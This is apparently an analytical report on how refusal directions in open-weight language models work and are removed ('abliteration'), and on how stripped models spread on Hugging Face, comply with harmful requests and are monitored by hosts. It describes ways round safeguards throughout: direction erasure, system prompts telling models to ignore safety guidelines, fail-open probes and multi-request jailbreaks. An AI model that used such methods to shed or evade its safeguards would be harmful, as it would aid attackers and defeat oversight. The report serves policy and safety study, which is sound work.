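The erasing tests also suggest a shared core, though less clearly. In a pool of refused requests covering all the types, erasing a direction that reflected the whole pool stopped 87% of refusals in Qwen, 81% in Gemma 2 and 70% in Llama 3. Erasing the direction for a single type usually stopped far fewer, and never more than 14.1% in Gemma 2.

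Those low figures are hard to reconcile with another of the team's tests, in which erasing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse. The two tests used different prompts, but about 65% of the pooled prompts concerned safety or content policy, so the 1.8% stopped by a safety direction in Gemma 2 is lower than one would expect. The evidence for a shared core looks solid, though the exact share of refusals that any one direction controls remains uncertain.

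In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled the wording more tightly by writing pairs of prompts on the same topic in nearly the same words, such as a request for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist and one for a real person's private number. A model should decline the first because it can't know the answer and the second because answering would be wrong. Each prompt also had a harmless version for comparison, giving 213 sets of four.

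Across six models, the directions for these two kinds of refusal had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. These values are higher than Joad and colleagues typically found, perhaps because the wording was matched and because they are peak values. The parts of the directions specific to each kind of refusal became prominent in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first selects refusal and then selects the grounds for it.

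A probe trained to recognise safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on "I don't know" refusals, but one trained on "I don't know" refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

A model that has lost its safety refusals can still refuse requests when instructed to. Wang and colleagues told models to refuse every request, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Erasing the safety direction did little to stop these refusals. Even sets of five directions chosen to control them did not do so reliably. They had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent.

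This probably doesn't fully explain why Llama-2 kept refusing when its system prompt was in place. When Wang and colleagues told their models to refuse only harmful requests, erasing the safety direction still suppressed the refusals.

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for what it does, and accepted that it might represent "harm" or "danger". *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's gpt-oss, the directions for recognising harm and for refusing are almost at right angles, with a similarity of 0.16. If other models are similar, a model that no longer refuses may still recognise that a request is harmful, and a probe might detect that recognition. But the measurement comes from only one model, which had not been edited to stop refusing.

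### What else changes when refusal goes

The edit mostly leaves a model's general abilities intact, which makes a stripped model more of a concern. Arditi and colleagues tested models before and after the edit on MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (science questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems). Llama-3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, from 71.8% to 71.5% on ARC and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K. Most of the other models changed just as little, although Yi 34B lost 1.4 points on MMLU.

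TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, was the exception. Scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Some change is unsurprising, because the benchmark includes questions on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

Wollschläger and colleagues found larger losses in newer models. Gemma 2 9B's score, for example, fell from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing the directions they had found themselves caused losses about 40% smaller on average. Part of the damage therefore comes from the choice of direction rather than from the loss of refusal itself.

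Exam scores are a poor measure of a model's inclinations, such as how cautious it is when the evidence is unclear. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested these inclinations with a task unrelated to refusal. ("Abliteration" is a nickname for removing the refusal direction from the weights.) Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall, answering five times per stock each week for 18 weeks. Two original models and their abliterated copies made 21,600 decisions in total from identical briefings. The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

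The stripped copy of a Gemma 4 model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the stripped copy of a Qwen3 model did so 7.4 points more often. The market rose over the whole period, but the gap also appeared in the weeks when the market fell. None of the models showed any skill at picking stocks.

The models also had to write a sentence criticizing their own decision. In these sentences, words of doubt or risk fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per hundred words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma, a drop too small to matter much in practice.

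The rise in optimism is the strongest of these results, because Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting the data. He chose the final list of doubt words afterwards, and his registered prediction about how often the models would report low confidence failed. The study also covers only one task in one language. Both stripped copies came from the same publisher, whose procedure isn't fully public, so something other than the loss of the refusal direction may have contributed to the results.

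Fafuła also found that one stripped copy came with an outdated formatting file that garbled the model's instructions, so he had to discard that run and repeat it with the correct file. A downloaded stripped model may therefore contain other people's mistakes. A company that uses one as an agent, perhaps only to avoid needless refusals, could also find that the model's judgement on unrelated matters has changed.

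### The version of the claim that survives

Later evidence is mixed on whether models newer than the 2024 ones resist removal of the refusal direction. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) made five comparisons between an older and a newer release. After removal, the newer model retained between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than the older one. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, report that removal worked on a model with a trillion weights, though some of the 24 models they tested resisted it.

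In many open chat models, changing one internal direction is enough to switch off most refusals of harmful requests. This doesn't work in every model, other directions also work, and some refusals have other sources. These experiments need access to a model's activations, and Arditi and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over to proprietary systems.

Someone who has the weights needs only one refusal direction that works, so it matters little to them how many the model has. The number matters more to developers who want refusals to survive editing, because a defence built around one direction could leave the others exposed.

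## What can people who download the weights add or remove?

Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them on their own machines controls that copy as fully as an API provider controls its service. They can remove the refusal direction from the weights and add safeguards that the developer never supplied. The developer can recommend safeguards but has no technical means of making anyone use them.

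### What a user can add

The easiest safeguard to add is a guard model, a language model used as a text filter. Llama Guard, for example, sorts prompts and answers into hazard categories.

Adding a probe is harder because the probe has to run inside the serving engine. Khatri released Undercurrent, the library described earlier, as open source in 2026. It works with vLLM and with Transformers, Hugging Face's software for running models. The user writes a short configuration file that specifies which layers and tokens to read and which probe receives the data.

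An inline probe makes the model wait for a score before it produces the next token, so it can end a harmful answer partway through. An asynchronous probe processes a queue of activations while the model keeps writing. This adds no delay, but the probe can't block anything and may fall behind. When Khatri tested a deliberately slow one, it processed 479 of 1,008 activations and the library discarded the rest. A user can make the model wait for the queue instead, but this cut the model's output by 53% in the same test.

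Anyone who sets a time limit on an inline probe also has to decide what happens when the probe crashes or runs out of time. The answer can either continue unchecked ("failing open") or stop ("failing closed"). Khatri recommends failing open for monitors of quality, and failing closed where unchecked text would be worse than a cut-off answer. With failing closed, a faulty probe can cut off harmless answers. To limit this, the library logs a warning after five failures in a row, by default, then drops the time limit and waits for the probe as long as it takes. An operator with paying customers might still prefer to fail open, and a customer couldn't tell from an ordinary reply which setting the operator had picked.

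The library doesn't include any trained probes. As a demonstration, Khatri used GPT-2, a small, old model, to train one that detects toxic comments. Training took 2,000 labelled comments and about four minutes on a laptop. The probe gave a polite sentence about a recipe a score of 0.025 and an insult 0.991, and it ended the reply to the insult after one token. But it classified only about 78% of new comments correctly, where guessing would get 50%, and Khatri says it is not a usable toxicity detector. Reflection AI needed around a million labelled passages for its cyber probe. Installing a probe is now fairly easy, but training a good one is still a lot of work for somebody with a single server.

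Support for vLLM is also experimental. Khatri has validated it only with a single worker process, but operators usually split the largest models across several chips and workers. The library won't run with more than one worker unless the user overrides a check. The model also generates at least one more token after the probe raises an alarm.

Users who host a model themselves can also steer it, using research libraries that let them edit activations while the model runs. These libraries are designed for one experiment at a time, so a live service would need extra engineering.

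### What a user can leave out

Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without a guard model, probe, system prompt or logs. This takes no skill, since the user would have had to install most of these. Trained-in refusal is the only safeguard that both comes with the weights and takes effort to remove, though in many models not much.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, takes the same view. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) states that "safeguards for open-weight models can be circumvented when self-hosted". CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier.

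CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, using the compressed version that Z.ai seems to serve to its customers. It did not use Z.ai's API and warns that results there might differ, especially for safeguards. Its tests therefore measured the refusals in the weights, without anything Z.ai may add when serving the model.

Those refusals were uneven. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that required developing a working attack on a known software flaw, so a user with that aim wouldn't have needed to remove its refusals first.

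CAISI did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed. It based its statement about self-hosting on what researchers know about open-weight models generally, so the statement doesn't show how much effort it would take to remove this model's safeguards. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompts.

### What the developer loses at release

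If red-teamers find a prompt that always gets around a model's refusals, an API provider can respond for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish corrected weights, but each user decides whether to install them, and the people who most want to exploit the weakness have the best reason to keep the old ones.

The developer also can't see what people do with the model. A downloaded model can run without an internet connection, and it sends nothing back to the developer. *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes how people build weights into "stacks the releasing lab will never observe". This also makes the safeguards harder to improve. Anthropic could test its new classifier on a month of real requests before relying on it, but an open-weight developer sees such requests only if it also runs a service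 or if users choose to share them.

The developer also cannot force users to run a monitor. It could publish a probe with the weights and write software that does not start without the probe, but users can edit that software or load the weights into a different inference engine.

Finally, the developer loses the ability to recall the file. Deleting it from the developer's page stops new downloads there but doesn't affect the copies people already have. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the threat-research company 10a Labs traced how stripped models spread on Hugging Face. Each original stripped model had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, which other people had compressed to run on home computers and uploaded under their own accounts. The people who strip models are mostly not the people who repackage them, and the two groups don't seem to coordinate, so taking down one account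 also leaves copies elsewhere.

One account that had uploaded 936 of these copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the study collected its data. 10a Labs writes that the models still exist as further copies but doesn't report how many of the 936 it could find.

### How many stripped models are there?

Nobody has an exact count of models stripped of their safeguards, because each is an ordinary file that researchers have to recognise from its name or description. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (*Future Internet*, 2025) searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered" in names, tags and descriptions, and excluded image generators and other models that don't write text. It found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025.

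New repositories appeared at an increasing rate, which rose most sharply in the second half of 2024, and growth then slowed in 2025. The count is probably higher than the number of models altered to stop them refusing, because the search terms included "roleplay", which also matches many models without that change, and because repackaged copies count separately.

10a Labs used GPT-5 to try to separate original stripped models from copies. It collected 17,727 candidate repositories using a longer list of search terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese. For January 2024 to early March 2026, it found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies. The team didn't check the sorting against human judgement, so its error rate is unknown.

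The slowdown that Sokhansanj saw did not last. In November 2025 a free tool appeared that automates removal. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Models made with the tool were 54% of new originals in early 2026. More than 150 a month were made in other or unidentified ways, so the tool may not explain the whole rise. Some of these may also have been made with the tool, because a fifth of all the originals carry no information about how they were made.

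The NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) gives a more recent figure of over 6,000 abliterated models listed on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. This figure covers only models stripped by removing the refusal direction, yet it exceeds 10a Labs' count of original stripped models, which includes all methods. This is most likely because the NPR figure includes repackaged copies, though the story doesn't explain how the models were counted.

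The largest count, 11,598 "uncensored" models, uses a much broader definition. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified these models by tracing which models and datasets others were built from. They included models that lack safety training, such as the original Mistral 7B, which had no safeguard to remove because its developer released it without moderation.

| Source | Date | What it counted | Number |
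|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories that matched search terms, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Compressed copies of stripped models | 8,164 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models with the refusal direction removed | Over 6,000 |

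The stripped models and copies that 10a Labs found, together with blends of several models, make up less than half a percent of the public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 of these repositories at the end of February 2026. The share is a poor measure of danger, though, because anyone who wants a stripped model needs only one that is capable.

### What downloads show about use

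Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across his 8,608 repositories. For comparison, one popular model with its safeguards intact, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million by itself.

Both figures count downloads rather than people. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files in a repository, including requests that fetch only a file's details. The totals are not adjusted for repeat downloads by the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. A company that starts a new cloud machine every morning could add a download a day even if only one employee uses the model. Someone else might download a model once and serve it to thousands of people, or share it by a route that Hugging Face doesn't track. Download figures were also missing for about a tenth of Sokhansanj's repositories.

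Downloads show that people or their machines are fetching a file, but not who is using the model or for what. Large changes over time probably mean something. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open-model adoption, uses downloads as its main measure and supplements them with other evidence of which models people use.

Public software gives a better idea of what people use stripped models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended a stripped model. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The team classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could be used for good or bad purposes. These percentages don't measure how much the applications are used, since any one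 of them might have thousands of users or none.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the removal tool appeared and coincided with stripped models becoming easier to install. If 10a Labs is right to link the rise to easier installation, the number of stripped models matters less than how convenient a few of them are.

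Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 computers in 130 countries that ran one popular program for local models and were reachable from the open internet. At least 201 had standing instructions that told the model to ignore its safety guidelines. The true number could be higher, because the researchers could see only some of the prompts. The count also doesn't show how many machines were running stripped models, since the researchers identified the 201 by their prompts. Most people who run a model at home don't expose it to the internet, so a scan would miss them.

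Direct evidence of harmful use is mostly anecdotal. NPR's examples include a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, but nothing in the story confirms the claim.

### How stripped models answer harmful requests

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, most of them without a jailbreak. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion.

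He used GPT-5 to judge whether the models had complied, and its verdicts matched his own in 99.7% of 300 sampled cases. The choice of models is weaker, because five unmodified models can't be the originals of 20 modified ones, so part of the gap might reflect differences between model families. One of the five unmodified models complied with 39% of the requests.

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, published *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, a pilot test on terrorist misuse that graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15% they began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, which a test that only checks for an apology would miss. About a third of all responses gave an attacker useful help beyond what a web search would easily find.

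Two of the 27 were stripped models, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. These numbers fit with Sokhansanj's, but two models are a very small sample, and if the responses were spread evenly across the models, each percentage rests on fewer than a hundred answers. A stripped model that confidently gives the wrong chemistry also counts as complying, and the published summary doesn't include how often these two gave help that would work.

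The pilot used English only and covered 26 of 151 kinds of misuse. Each request was a single message, which probably makes the ordinary models look safer than they are. Presenting the same request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, and a person who could argue back might get further. The stripped models had almost no room to get worse, so the gap between stripped and ordinary models is likely smaller against a persistent attacker than the pilot suggests. Some ordinary models also did badly, and two from Mistral ranked at the bottom with the two stripped models.

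### Legitimate reasons to remove refusals

Security researchers need answers that a cautious model won't give. With an open-weight model, they can make their own helpful-only version instead of asking the developer for one. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails are also useful for catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at a US government-supported research centre, suggested that police could use them to simulate possible attacks. Academic researchers need them too. Fafuła could not have measured the side effects of removing safeguards without stripped copies to test.

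Other people are tired of having harmless requests refused. By Reflection AI's own measurement, its Beam model fails to comply with nearly one in five of them. That could be a daily nuisance for someone processing court records or writing crime fiction.

The Hugging Face break-in is the best-known case of refusals hindering defenders. Running GLM-5.2 itself let the company get its logs analysed and gave it some privacy. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes that none of the attacker's data, or the credentials in it, left the company's systems. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that the episode shows how open models help defenders. He would put more effort into responsible use and less into making the models themselves safe, though he still wants them to refuse clearly criminal requests.

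Ng's point about open models seems right, but the case is a weaker argument for removing their safeguards. Hugging Face names the ordinary GLM-5.2 and doesn't mention altering it. The company needed only a model that refused less to begin with, running on its own machines.

Some people object to the refusals on principle. The developer of the removal tool told NPR that a handful of companies shouldn't decide what is acceptable to ask, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would lock in their power. Many people who would never remove a model's refusals might agree with the first point. But removing them to get franker answers about politics will usually also make the model more willing to help with explosives.

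A careful user can limit this by stripping a model and then adding a guard model that blocks only what they choose. A hospital, for example, could allow frank questions about overdoses and still block requests for malware. But the guard model runs separately on the hospital's system, so anyone who gets a copy of the stripped model gets it without the guard.

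## What can third-party hosts and model repositories add or remove?

Most people use large models through a company's service, and those who want the weights usually get them from a repository. A company that hosts an open-weight model can do anything a home user can, but its choices affect all its customers. A cloud company that resells a closed model has to follow the developer's terms. A repository that only stores files doesn't run the model, so it can't read the model's activations.

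### Closed models on a cloud company's service

Amazon runs the serving stack for the closed models it sells through Bedrock. On Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service, Anthropic operates the Claude service itself, whether customers choose Microsoft's machines or Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models are available on Microsoft's machines, so Claude Fable presumably runs on Anthropic's.

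A developer's access to the systems running its model affects how quickly it can change a safeguard. On Foundry, Anthropic can adjust a probe's threshold itself. On Bedrock, it can't access the accounts where Claude runs, so it would presumably have to send Amazon new software. Amazon could in principle run a copy of Claude without the probe, but it would risk losing the right to sell the model.

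Anthropic's probes probably run on these clouds, but this isn't certain. Under *Covered Models*, Anthropic's policy for its most capable models, the rules "follow the model" to every cloud and real-time safety classifiers apply to all traffic. The policy doesn't specify whether those classifiers read activations or text, but the weapons classifier Anthropic has described in its research starts with a probe. Amazon's own classifiers appear to be text filters, since an earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* defines a classifier as an algorithm that processes a model's inputs and outputs.

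A classifier that judges one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread over many. In one kind of jailbreak, the attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt and hopes that one gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* uses this example to explain why, since June 2026, the company has required prompts and answers from covered models to be kept for 30 days. The policy covers text, not activations, so someone would have to run an old conversation through the model again to score it with a new probe.

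The rules on who can read that text have changed since Claude Fable 5 came out. At first, Bedrock customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, where people could review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that customers had chosen Bedrock because it stood between them and the developers. AWS now keeps the text, and its own staff may review it. The data-sharing mode still exists as an old setting, but AWS says it doesn't currently share customers' content with developers.

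InfoQ reported in July 2026, citing Microsoft's documentation, that flagged text on Foundry can go to Anthropic's Trust and Safety team even when the model runs on Microsoft's machines. The table shows the arrangements for Claude Fable under the standard rules.

| Where the customer uses Claude Fable | Who runs the serving stack | Who stores the text | Who may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
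| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon staff |
| Google Cloud | Anthropic doesn't specify | Google Cloud | Anthropic doesn't specify |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic doesn't specify | Anthropic's Trust and Safety team |

Amazon applies lighter checks to OpenAI's closed models. According to the current edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* for its European cloud, Amazon keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and analyses it automatically. AWS doesn't say whether the classifier is its own or OpenAI's.

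### Asking for less monitoring

Customers can ask for less monitoring, but this mostly affects the monitoring of stored text. On Bedrock, any customer can set its account to store nothing, but Amazon then blocks its requests to models that require storage, such as Claude Fable. AWS and the model's developer decide together whether to grant some organisations an exception for a particular model. Microsoft says "managed customers" can apply to modify its abuse monitoring on the models it sells directly.

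Anthropic is replacing its temporary exceptions with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer can store the text in its own cloud account, where automated systems search it for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read them. Anthropic promises equivalent controls on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026, according to The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models*.

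This should work well when a criminal steals a bank employee's login, because the bank wants to know about it, but less well if the people receiving the alerts are the ones misusing the model. Anthropic limits that risk by choosing who is eligible, and it still applies its real-time classifiers to customers whose text isn't stored.

Customers can also weaken a closed model's refusals by fine-tuning it, and Amazon has some control over this. In the earlier version of its abuse-detection page, AWS warns that a fine-tuning job can fail if automated tests find that the model's answers conflict with the developer's policies. AWS's classifiers may also monitor the fine-tuned models that customers use.

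The developer of a closed model can still withdraw it from a third-party cloud. InfoQ reported that on 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 became available on Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access for every user, citing a US government export-control directive. Anthropic later made the model available again. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it this way, because the hosts have their own copies.

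### Hosts that serve an open-weight model as released

A host that serves an open-weight model could attach a probe for all its customers, and none of them could turn it off. The host also sees real requests, which the developer may not, so it would have better data for training the probe and setting its threshold.

A host that offers twenty models, though, needs a separate probe for each. Each probe would also slow its model slightly, which matters to a host that competes on price with others serving the same weights. A customer who dislikes the probe can move to another host.

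Amazon Web Services (AWS) says it stores flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models but exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models on the same service. AWS doesn't give a reason, but a likely explanation is that developers have more bargaining power when they control access to a model. According to AWS, human review of Claude Fable is a condition the developer sets for access. OpenAI can't withhold weights it has already released, though it could have set conditions in the licence.

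Some monitoring still applies to gpt-oss despite the exemption. AWS says it may use automated abuse detection across Bedrock, and it checks images for child sexual abuse material. But its abuse-detection pages don't mention probes that read activations.

Even a developer that serves its own open-weight model may add little. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, while Moonshot was the only company serving it. Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, reports in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that the safeguards did not stop the model from trying to develop working attacks on software. Moonshot could have attached a probe to its service. The test doesn't show whether it did, but if so, the probe didn't block the attempts.

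### Hosts that change the model first

A host can also change a model's refusals before serving it. In 2025 the search company Perplexity further trained R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to answer questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity then offered the altered model to its customers and published the weights.

Perplexity edited a model's weights to remove refusals that served political censorship, not refusals to help with weapons or break-ins. But another company with the same control over the weights could remove those too. A customer who sees only the answers can't easily tell how far such an edit went, so a host's stated aim doesn't establish what else it changed.

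On 31 August 2026, a Palo Alto startup began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, with most of its refusals removed. The company advertises it for "offensive cyber, red teaming, and agent testing work" (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). Customers can use it in a web browser or through an API. A co-founder argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to move quickly, according to the cybersecurity news site SC Media.

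That argument is reasonable for some customers. A company that wants to test whether its network can withstand an AI-assisted attack needs a model that will carry one out. SC Media found that some security firms value such services, while others would rather fine-tune existing models. Fine-tuning lets a firm get the behaviour it needs without a service that is open to everyone else, but the firm needs the skills and hardware to do it.

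A spokesperson told Wright that the service's models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company also offers customers a moderation layer where they can set their own rules, and says it is working on preventing violence. But it hadn't introduced robust identity checks when SC Media reported on it. The moderation layer helps a business that offers the model to the public, but it doesn't stop a customer who wants harmful answers, because that customer can leave it off.

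The technology site TechCrunch tested the service and got both code for stealing passwords saved in the Chrome browser and help growing a dangerous pathogen, according to an October article by Wright. The test shows that the model would comply with such requests, but not whether the pathogen instructions were correct.

Anthropic's researchers made their own stripped copy of GLM-5.3 and tested it and the original on three public collections of harmful requests. The original scored about 90% for refusal on all three, while the stripped copy scored 3%, 2% and 12% (Wright, 2026, *AI’s ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*). Anthropic found no significant loss of ability in the stripped copy. The startup's copy wasn't part of these tests and may refuse more or less. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but its results are close to what other researchers have found with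 other stripped models.

The original model wasn't very secure either. In Anthropic's simulations, simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Customers don't need those techniques if the refusals have already been removed.

Critics of the service object to both the product and how easy it is to buy. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared models stripped of safeguards to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them to cause harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it alarming that American companies were selling "access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation". Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor, expected a grey market of similar companies to follow.

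The second objection seems stronger, because a hosted service reaches people who could never run the model themselves. Hadley points out that a model with 2.8 trillion weights is far too large to run on home equipment, but that its size protects nobody once someone with enough machines serves a copy without the safeguards. In October the startup added a cheaper model, the same week researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Defenders needed to test their sites quickly, and attackers could use the same model to look for sites that hadn't installed the fix.

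Yet a hosted service can be safer than a download if its operator adds safeguards. The operator can check who its customers are and close accounts. It could also attach a probe to a stripped model, whose activations may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones although the model no longer refuses them. Nobody appears to have tested a commercial service built this way. The startup instead advertises that it keeps no prompts or answers, which protects honest customers but leaves no records in which to look for attacks spread over many requests.

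### What a repository can do

A model repository can delete files, close accounts, or make users agree to conditions before a download. It can't attach a probe to a model or steer it, and it has no access to the conversations people have with a model after downloading it.

Hugging Face also works with the security company Protect AI to scan files for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. These scans protect users from downloading files that attack their computers. A model whose safeguards have been removed can still pass, because it may contain only ordinary weights. Hugging Face would have to run the model and send it harmful requests to find out whether it refuses them.

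Hugging Face's content policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The policy also tells uploaders to reduce the risk that people will use a model to create child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* labels this clause as a rule for Australian users. Hugging Face can remove the content or suspend the accounts of uploaders who break the rules.

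The rule on cyberattacks depends on what "designed" means. Someone who removes a model's refusals so they can write crime fiction hasn't designed a hacking tool, even though the model may now write malware on request. If they made the same change and advertised the result to hackers, they probably would have, even though the two files could be identical.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3 with a name indicating that it was intended for offensive cyber operations. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that the same uploader still had several other stripped models on the site in November, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could download only after accepting conditions. Other uploaders also offered models for offensive hacking, and the creators of one claimed that it had produced working ransomware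 in their tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

One removal is not enough to establish what rule Hugging Face follows. It may have acted on a complaint or been working through a long list. But if it relied on the model's name, the uploader could have avoided removal by choosing a different name. A model whose creators say they tested it by generating ransomware seems to fit the ban on malicious code at least as well as the model Hugging Face removed.

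Part of the difficulty is scale, since there are thousands of stripped models among millions of repositories. Hugging Face relies partly on reports from users. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion, so other people can see the complaint, but so can the uploader, who is notified. In an earlier dispute over tools for making sexual deepfakes, a spokesperson said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and invited people to report it by email. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* notes that the accounts its reporters had reviewed were still active at publication. Transformer had sent Hugging Face a list of the pages only shortly before, so this is weak evidence of how the company responds to such a list.

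People who work on the technology disagree about whether a repository should store models stripped of their safeguards. The developer of a popular removal tool told Stokel-Walker that stripping a model just turns it into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering a stripped model to everyone. Arditi, whose research showed how a small edit could remove refusals, said he felt "a bit torn".

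Woodward's distinction matters because many people who could download a stripped model would never make one. Deleting stripped models from the biggest repository slows these people down and may deter the least determined, but it does much less against a group with its own engineers. Deletion also hinders researchers who need stripped models, though Hugging Face could reduce this problem by approving individual users instead of deleting the models.

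When one site bans a model, users can also move the files to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. It gave uploaders a short period before removing the models, and users organised to copy them to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they did it. If Civitai had removed the models without warning, users might have copied fewer of them, but people who had already downloaded copies could still have uploaded them elsewhere.

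## Who can check that a safeguard is present and working?

Most people who rely on a safeguard can't inspect it. A hospital that rents a model from a third-party host sees only the model's text, and has to trust what the host says about the weights and any probes attached to them. How much an outsider can check depends on whether they can see the model's activations, its weights, or the settings of the serving stack.

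### What each kind of access can show

Suppose a customer sends 100 different requests for malware through an API and gets 100 refusals. Something is blocking those requests, and it probably lets through fewer than 3% of requests of that kind. But trained-in refusal, a probe or a text filter could each have produced this result. The cause matters if the customer plans to switch hosts, because the first host's probe would not move with the model. Sometimes an answer stops mid-sentence, which suggests that a monitor cut it off. A customer who tests further may lose the account, because the tests look just like abuse.

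An assessor who can read activations can test a probe directly by running labelled prompts through the model, recording the probe's scores, and counting the misses and false alarms at the provider's threshold. The probe produces a score even when the model would have refused anyway, so the assessor can tell the probe's errors apart from the model's. If the probe's blocking is turned off, the assessor can also measure the model's trained-in refusals separately.

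This kind of test covers only the configuration the assessor was given. The provider might use a higher threshold for ordinary customers, or exempt some of them. The assessor needs the settings and logs of the live service to find that out.

Open weights allow the most thorough checks of the model itself. Anyone can download the file, compare it with the developer's copy, count its refusals, and measure how well they survive an edit. But these checks don't show which file a particular host has loaded, so they wouldn't detect a host that advertised the original GLM-5.3 and served a copy with the safeguards removed.

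### Outside assessors at closed developers

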